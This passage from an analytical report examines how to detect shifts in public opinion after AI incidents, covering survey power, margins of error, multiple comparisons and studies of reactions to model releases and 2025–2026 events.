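where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers differ. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed for 80 per cent of estimates to pass it.

A standard deviation of 1.7 is a reasonable assumption for the daily survey. Jones's comparison of men and women implies about 1.6 within each sex, and the gap between the sexes raises the total to about 1.7. The individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

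The survey reaches 11 people a day, so the 14 days on each side of an incident provide 154 people per group. The smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × 1.7 × √(2/154), or 0.54 points, which is as large as the fall in support over the survey's first two years. When a reviewer asked Jones for a power analysis, he replied that he had chosen the number of respondents based on cost, since he was paying for the survey himself.

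| Days on each side | People per group | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 154 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 990 | 0.21 |
| 412 | 4,532 | 0.10 |

Detecting a shift of 0.1 points requires about 4,500 people in each group, or 412 days of interviews on each side of the incident. But at the rate of decline since spring 2025, support would fall by 1.1 points between the middle of one period and the middle of the next, eleven times the shift being measured. The only practical way to detect a 0.1-point shift around one incident is to interview more people each day, about 324 for 14-day groups. At Jones's cost of about 40 cents a person, including fees, this would come to roughly $47,000 a year.

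A panel, which interviews the same people twice, would need fewer people. If answers in the two interviews had a correlation of 0.7, about 1,360 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.1 points, assuming the first interview didn't affect answers in the second.

With small samples, even significant results are misleading because they exaggerate the effect. Suppose an incident lowers support by 0.2 points. With 154 people per group, the chance of a significant result, known as the test's power, is about 18 per cent, and only estimates of at least 0.38 points count as significant. Anyone who detected the drop would therefore report it as at least 1.9 times its true size. Low power is common. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected more than 16,000 tests from political science and found that the median analysis had about 10 per cent power.

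By the same arithmetic, a 30-day average of 330 people's answers has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, but Jones published a margin of about 0.05. A margin that narrow would need about 4,400 people, over 13 times as many as answered. The calculation may have used the spread of the daily averages, which is only about 0.5, but divided it by the square root of 330 people instead of 30 days, which would give a margin of 0.055.

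Other figures from the same survey support the wider margin. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) fitted a straight line to the first 214 daily averages. The confidence interval for the line's slope implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 for individual answers, close to the figure from the comparison of men and women.

Margins of error that are too small can make it seem that an incident changed opinion when it may not have. In that version, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 1.16 in the last 30. The published intervals, 0.94 to 1.03 and 1.11 to 1.21, do not overlap, so a reader would conclude that support had clearly risen. But the rise of 0.17 points is well within the margin of error for the difference, which should be about 0.26. The straight line also showed no clear trend.

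### The danger of choosing incidents afterwards

By the end of May 2026, the daily survey had run long enough for 27 separate comparisons of one fortnight with the next. Even if opinion had never changed, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one comparison was statistically significant, and the largest difference would typically be about 0.43 points. Someone who noticed that difference and looked through that month's news would almost certainly find an AI incident that seemed to explain it.

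The number of possible tests also grows quickly when researchers can choose what to compare. Ten incidents, three lengths of time and five groups of people make 150 tests, of which seven or eight would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Real surveys have shown double that rate of false positives, which would raise the number to about 15.

Frese (2024), in *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer*, analysed 1,095 estimates from 64 articles that used the unexpected-event design. About half were statistically significant, but Frese used a statistical model to estimate that only a third would have been if researchers had published every estimate. That would mean roughly one unpublished non-significant estimate for every significant one in print.

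A researcher can remove much of this freedom by publishing a rule for selecting incidents before they happen. The rule might include every AI incident that at least three of five named newspapers put on their front pages within two days. It must also fix the date of each incident. Otherwise, a researcher could choose between R1's release and the market reaction a week later, depending on which gave the more interesting result.

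With a list, researchers can also correct for the number of tests. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide from a network of social scientists, distinguishes the chance of getting any false positive across all the tests from the share of positive results that are false. The simplest way to control the chance of any false positive is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of incidents. With ten incidents, each test must meet a threshold of 0.5 per cent, which raises the smallest detectable shift in the 14-day comparison from 0.54 to 0.71 points.

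Combining similar incidents is often better than studying one. Averaging over ten gives 1,540 people per group and can detect an average shift of 0.17 points. Averaging over thirty could detect a shift of 0.1 points, but thirty incidents with separate four-week periods would take more than two years. The average would show whether incidents of that kind usually change opinion, but not which ones did.

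A survey result from one event may not hold for similar events. One study found that Italians became more favourable to immigration after hundreds of migrants drowned in a shipwreck near Lampedusa in 2013, but it had fewer than 250 respondents. In *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths*, Frese (2025) applied the same method to 15 later shipwrecks and more than 100,000 answers. Only one shipwreck had a significant effect in the main analysis, and that effect was less than a quarter of the size reported for Lampedusa. The original result could still be right for Lampedusa, which received unusually heavy news coverage, but it is a poor guide to how shipwrecks generally affect opinion.

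### Testing the next incident

A researcher with a daily survey could test the next AI incident as follows.

1. Before it happens, publish the rule for selecting incidents, the exact survey question, the periods to compare, the placebo questions and the smallest shift worth detecting.
2. Raise the daily sample in advance. Extra interviews after the incident help only a little, because nobody can go back and question more people from before it. With 154 people before, even an unlimited number afterwards could detect nothing smaller than 0.38 points. Suddenly recruiting more people could also change who answers.
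3. When an incident meets the rule, record its date before looking at the answers, along with other major news from those weeks.
4. Compare the groups' age, sex and other stable characteristics, adjust for any differences, and estimate the shift relative to the earlier trend.
5. Repeat the calculation on dates without an incident. If shifts as large as the one observed are common on those dates, the result is weak, whatever the standard p-value.
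6. Check the placebo questions. The daily survey already asks how willing people are to take risks, which an AI incident should hardly affect. Then check whether more people mention the incident in their written answers.
7. Publish the result even if there is no clear shift, so that others can combine it with results from other incidents.

A survey needs at least three periods after the incident to tell a brief shift from a lasting one. The table compares two immediate drops of 0.5 points, one that lasts and one that halves every week. The margins of error are for the daily survey at its present size, with the 90 days before the incident as the baseline.

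| Days after the incident | Lasting drop | Brief drop | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | −0.50 | −0.27 | ±0.29 |
| 15–42 | −0.50 | −0.04 | ±0.22 |
| 43–90 | −0.50 | 0.00 | ±0.18 |

The figures in the table assume that the analyst has already removed the earlier trend, and they depend heavily on that step. At the recent rate of decline, support would fall by 0.30 points between the middle of the baseline and the middle of the last period even without an incident. An analyst who ignored this would mistake a drop that had fully faded for a lasting one of 0.30 points. The trend estimate should therefore come from a period much longer than 90 days, and its uncertainty makes the true margins somewhat wider than those in the table.

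A shift has not necessarily faded just because it was significant at first and not later. The later estimate might have fallen only slightly, from just above the significance threshold to just below it. The proper test compares the first period directly with the last. The margin of error on that comparison is about 0.31 points for the daily survey, so the survey could confirm that a lasting drop of 0.5 was still there after two months, but it could not show that the brief drop had faded.

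## What have studies of particular AI events found?

Researchers have seldom used these designs to study AI incidents. Most of the evidence about particular AI events comes from social media posts, a Dutch panel, a lecture audience and a few experiments. But political scientists have studied other sudden events for decades, and their work helps explain why some events change policy and most do not.

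### When does an event change the agenda?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon examined how issues come to the attention of officials in Washington. He called a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event, and argued that such an event rarely keeps an issue on the agenda by itself. It has a lasting effect if it reinforces a worry that officials already have, if later study confirms the warning, or if similar events follow. Even then, officials need a workable proposal and favourable politics to act. Kingdon called the short period when all of these coincide a policy window.

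Thomas Birkland gave a stricter definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The last condition leaves officials and companies no time to play the problem down. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 met all the conditions. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before it passed a law in August 1990. Birkland also found that events had less effect when no organised group was ready to use them.

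ChatGPT's release doesn't fit this definition, because it did no obvious harm to any particular group. A better example is the algorithm that set English school-leavers' grades in August 2020, after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Students received the grades on 13 August, and the government abandoned the algorithm on 17 August. Everyone learned of the harm on the same morning, it affected a clear group, and a replacement was ready because teachers had already submitted their assessments.

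But an AI scandal can change politics without a sudden event. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting benefit fraud contributed to false accusations against thousands of families. The scandal came out slowly, and it still led the government to resign in 2021.

In the United States, an AI incident competes with many other concerns. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January 2026 that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. By Kingdon's reasoning, the same incident should have a larger effect now than it would have two years ago, because more people are already worried.

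### What people post about new models

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written in 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to label each post as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model it mentioned, and the labels mostly agreed with human readers' labels. They then compared posts from equal periods before and after each release. The table shows changes in percentage points.

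| Release | Share of positive posts | Share of negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

The most negative reaction was to DeepSeek R1, the model whose low cost had alarmed Nvidia's investors. The share of negative posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 points after the release, but the number of posts also rose, from 119 to 2,253. If the earlier posters had kept writing at the same rate, they would have produced only about 5 per cent of the later posts, so the negative share could have risen this much without anyone changing their mind. Many of the new posters wanted to use R1 and complained that the overloaded service kept failing, while others praised the model's engineering.

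The reaction to GPT-5 is better evidence that existing users were unhappy, because ChatGPT already had a large following on Reddit. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which some users relied on for work and others regarded as a companion. Complaints about lost features and forced upgrades rose sharply, then fell around the release of GPT-5.1 about three months later. Rahimzadeh and colleagues described this fall as a calming of the backlash rather than as enthusiasm.

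Some reactions had more to do with the launch than with the model. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated live voice conversation that most users could not yet try. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase of any theme. Claude Code, a programming tool that became widely available at the same time as Claude 4, contributed much to that model's warm reception.

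Another Reddit study, Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, found smaller changes in more than 230,000 posts from November 2022 to June 2025. About 31 per cent expressed trust in generative AI and 26 per cent distrust. Trust rose modestly around several releases in 2023, including GPT-4's, and distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference that November. The conference is a doubtful explanation, because OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, eleven days later and reinstated him within the week, and monthly figures can't separate the two events.

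The two Reddit studies also give different impressions of the general mood. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found nearly twice as many negative posts as positive ones, while the Drexel team found slightly more trust than distrust. These results are compatible, because someone can trust a program enough to use it every day and still complain when it changes.

In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that posts about ChatGPT on the Chinese social network Weibo became more positive after GPT-4 came out. They compared posts from the 105 days before the release with posts from the 51 days after it. Among posts about education, the positive and negative shares both changed by a statistically significant amount. Among posts about homework and among those about academic papers, only the positive share did.

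This improvement is hard to credit to GPT-4. Baidu launched a Chinese competitor, Ernie Bot, within two days of GPT-4. Posts matching the search for "cheating" also fell from about 15 a day to fewer than 3, so public debate may simply have moved on from an alarming subject. Tian and colleagues also searched for two new Microsoft products only in the later period, which added about 3,100 posts to that period.

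All these studies describe people who chose to post, and those people differ from the public. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warned that Reddit's AI forums attract technically minded early adopters, and that AI may have written some of the posts. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27 to 46 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, but Pew's measure of Americans' concern about AI was flat for the last two of those years. A popular product also does not necessarily make AI more popular. Claude 4, the best-received model in the table, came out in May 2025, about a month after Americans' support for AI development began to fall.

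### Did news about ChatGPT change opinions?

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly during 2023, a method that can show whether individuals changed their minds. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from leading Dutch news outlets. They estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how often the person used each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the interview. They also scored the articles' tone, so a regular reader of a critical newspaper would count as highly exposed to criticism.

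News coverage helped people find out about ChatGPT. In January and February 2023, 56 per cent of the 1,212 people in the analysis had heard of it. At each of the next three interviews, between 28 and 39 per cent of those who had been unaware of it at the previous interview had since heard of it. If people who left the panel learned at the same rate, about 88 per cent would have known of ChatGPT by the autumn. The researchers' model predicts that, among people who had not heard of ChatGPT, 45 per cent of those who saw little news about it would learn of it by the next interview, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw a lot.

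News exposure had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. Over the year, participants came to expect it to have a slightly smaller effect on society and became slightly more positive about it. People who had seen more critical coverage did not become significantly more negative than others. Exposure to strongly positive or negative articles also did not change how large an effect people expected, with an estimate of almost exactly zero and a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations.

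The true effect could be larger than this suggests. People remember their news habits imperfectly, and random errors in measuring exposure make its effect look smaller. The overall tone of Dutch coverage hardly changed during the year, so the panel could not show how readers would respond to a sudden increase in alarming stories. Dubèl and colleagues also had no interviews from before ChatGPT's release, so they could not measure any immediate effect of the launch.

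The Dutch results differ from Pew's in the United States, where concern about AI rose sharply during 2023. The two countries may have reacted differently, but the questions also differed. The Dutch panel rated only ChatGPT, while Pew asked about AI in general.

### An evening at Harvard

A talk can change the views of people who attend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience.

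*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

That 20-point rise exaggerates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could rise by 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The average rose by only 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of participants did not change their answer.

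| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, since people get more from an argument they have not heard before. But respondents reported their familiarity only after the event, and a talk that impressed them might also have made them feel they had known little about the subject, which would produce part of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

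The audience was unusual even before the event. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Of the about 180 people who attended the Harvard event, 40 completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Participants may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the surveys were anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they measured opinions immediately afterwards. Learning whether the change lasted would require another survey some weeks later.

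### Experiments with experience and information

In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, about using algorithms to make public decisions, such as who should receive parole or food stamps. Three days later, the workers could take another job, which had a $1 version and a more prestigious $3 version. The researchers randomly told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their version, and others that a human had. Both versions involved the same work, reading and rating expert comments about either AI or fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 workers completed another survey that appeared to come from a different employer.

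Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on workers' support for AI in public policy, even among those it had denied the better-paid job. Workers under the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they seem to have treated the experience as irrelevant to whether governments should use AI.

The comments about AI did change attitudes. Workers who read mostly positive comments became more supportive. This effect was at least four times the largest estimated effect of the algorithmic boss, and it lasted at least several days. Workers also responded to comments that contradicted their earlier views. The results may differ from those of the Dutch panel because the workers' exposure was stronger. They were paid to read eight comments closely, seven of them leaning the same way, while Dutch readers saw a mixture of articles and could skip any of them.

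Using AI as a tool had a different effect from working under it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 British adults three short writing and reading tasks in July 2023 and encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT. This group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the rest to see benefits in AI for themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

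Using ChatGPT increased participants' support for government-funded training but did not make them more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggested that participants expected to benefit personally and supported training because they were thinking of others who might lose out. The sample included only people who already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 per cent said they never used it. Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so their more favourable views could have faded by the next day.

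These results make it risky to treat "exposure to AI" as one thing, because an employer's algorithm, a helpful chatbot and an expert's warning can affect people differently. Findings also depend on which outcome is measured. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, cited by Haslberger and colleagues, information about technological risks increased support for slowing change, but not for compensating people who lost out. In experiments by Zhang, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not which policies they wanted.

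Experiments can also imitate a type of incident. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) exposed people to different ways campaigns use AI. This approach avoids the problem of several events happening at once, but everyone in the exposed group receives the information. After a real incident, many people hear nothing about it, and others hear about it mainly from politicians or friends who have already decided what it means.

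### Surveys during the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Several polls were running around the time of recent AI incidents, but none has produced a before-and-after test that isolates an incident's effect. For DeepSeek, the best data come from Jones's daily survey, which was running throughout January 2025. Its fitted trend in support for AI development kept rising until April, so the Nvidia sell-off is unlikely to have caused a large and lasting drop. With 11 respondents a day, the survey could easily have missed a smaller or briefer change.

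Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, became big news in April 2026. On 17 April, Renbarger (2026) suggested in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* that a "Mythos moment" might change attitudes to regulation. The polls from those weeks cannot test this prediction. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found that 47 per cent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 23 per cent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April, after the Mythos news, and asked which party would handle AI better. The Democrats led by 51 to 46 per cent, within the margin of error.

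The difference between these two polls doesn't measure a change in opinion, because they asked different people different questions. If YouGov had repeated its survey in late April with the same number of people, it could have detected a change of about 6 points in the share who trusted AI's accuracy. It would still have needed to check whether opinion was already changing.

That check matters because large changes were already happening before Mythos. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. If the March poll had been taken in May instead, many people would have attributed the 14-point rise to Mythos. In a Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but there were six months of other news between that poll and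 the one in March.

The next incident began on 21 October, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published about two weeks earlier, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). This provides a baseline, but no matching poll from just after the PHP news shows whether opinion changed. The incident also lacked some of Birkland's ingredients, since the public saw little direct harm and no particular group suffered.

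The technology outages of November 2026 affected far more people, including air passengers and bank customers. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that officials and companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. But Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 per cent of 1,050 likely voters surveyed on 18, 19 and 22 November believed the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack. Another 28 per cent thought they were a coincidence, and 26 per cent were unsure.

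These answers show how people explained the outages, not whether the outages changed their opinion of AI. AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one of them, since the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Anyone who believed that explanation would not have fitted neatly into either of Rasmussen's two main groups. The politics of an incident depends partly on which explanation people accept, because foreign attacks call for better defences and rushed repairs for better testing.

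A YouGov poll of 1,623 citizens from 20 to 23 November is more relevant. *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 per cent who were very worried. The poll also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether it needed more regulation. Those questions come straight after the ones on outages and cyberattacks in the published list. If respondents answered them in that order, thinking about computer failures could have made them warier of AI.

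Comparing the November answers with the Associated Press poll from October would not isolate the effect of the outages either, because the PHP flaws, the midterm elections and a sharp fall in AI shares all came between the two polls.

### How long do the effects last?

Of the public's responses to AI events, attention rises and fades fastest. The surge of Bluesky posts about DeepSeek, for example, ended within weeks. In the Netherlands, coverage of ChatGPT rose in early 2023 and then declined, but hardly anyone would have forgotten that the chatbot existed. A short burst of news can therefore make people permanently aware of something.

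Researchers know much less about how long attitudes stay changed. The Harvard and British studies measured opinions straight after the event, and the Mechanical Turk experiment followed people for about a week. Reactions on Reddit to some releases lasted only a few weeks, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues noted that their long comparison periods, 104 days on average for Google, could hide such short reactions. The rise in American concern during 2023 lasted, but it followed many months of AI news, and no study has traced it to a single event.

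Policy changes are rarer, but they can outlast both the news coverage and the public reaction. The American law passed after the Exxon Valdez spill is still in force more than 35 years later. An event can also change policy without changing public opinion. The government could abandon the grading algorithm without English students turning against AI in general, because the students wanted one decision reversed and ministers had an alternative ready. When concern about AI rises more generally, politicians have no such clear demand to meet.
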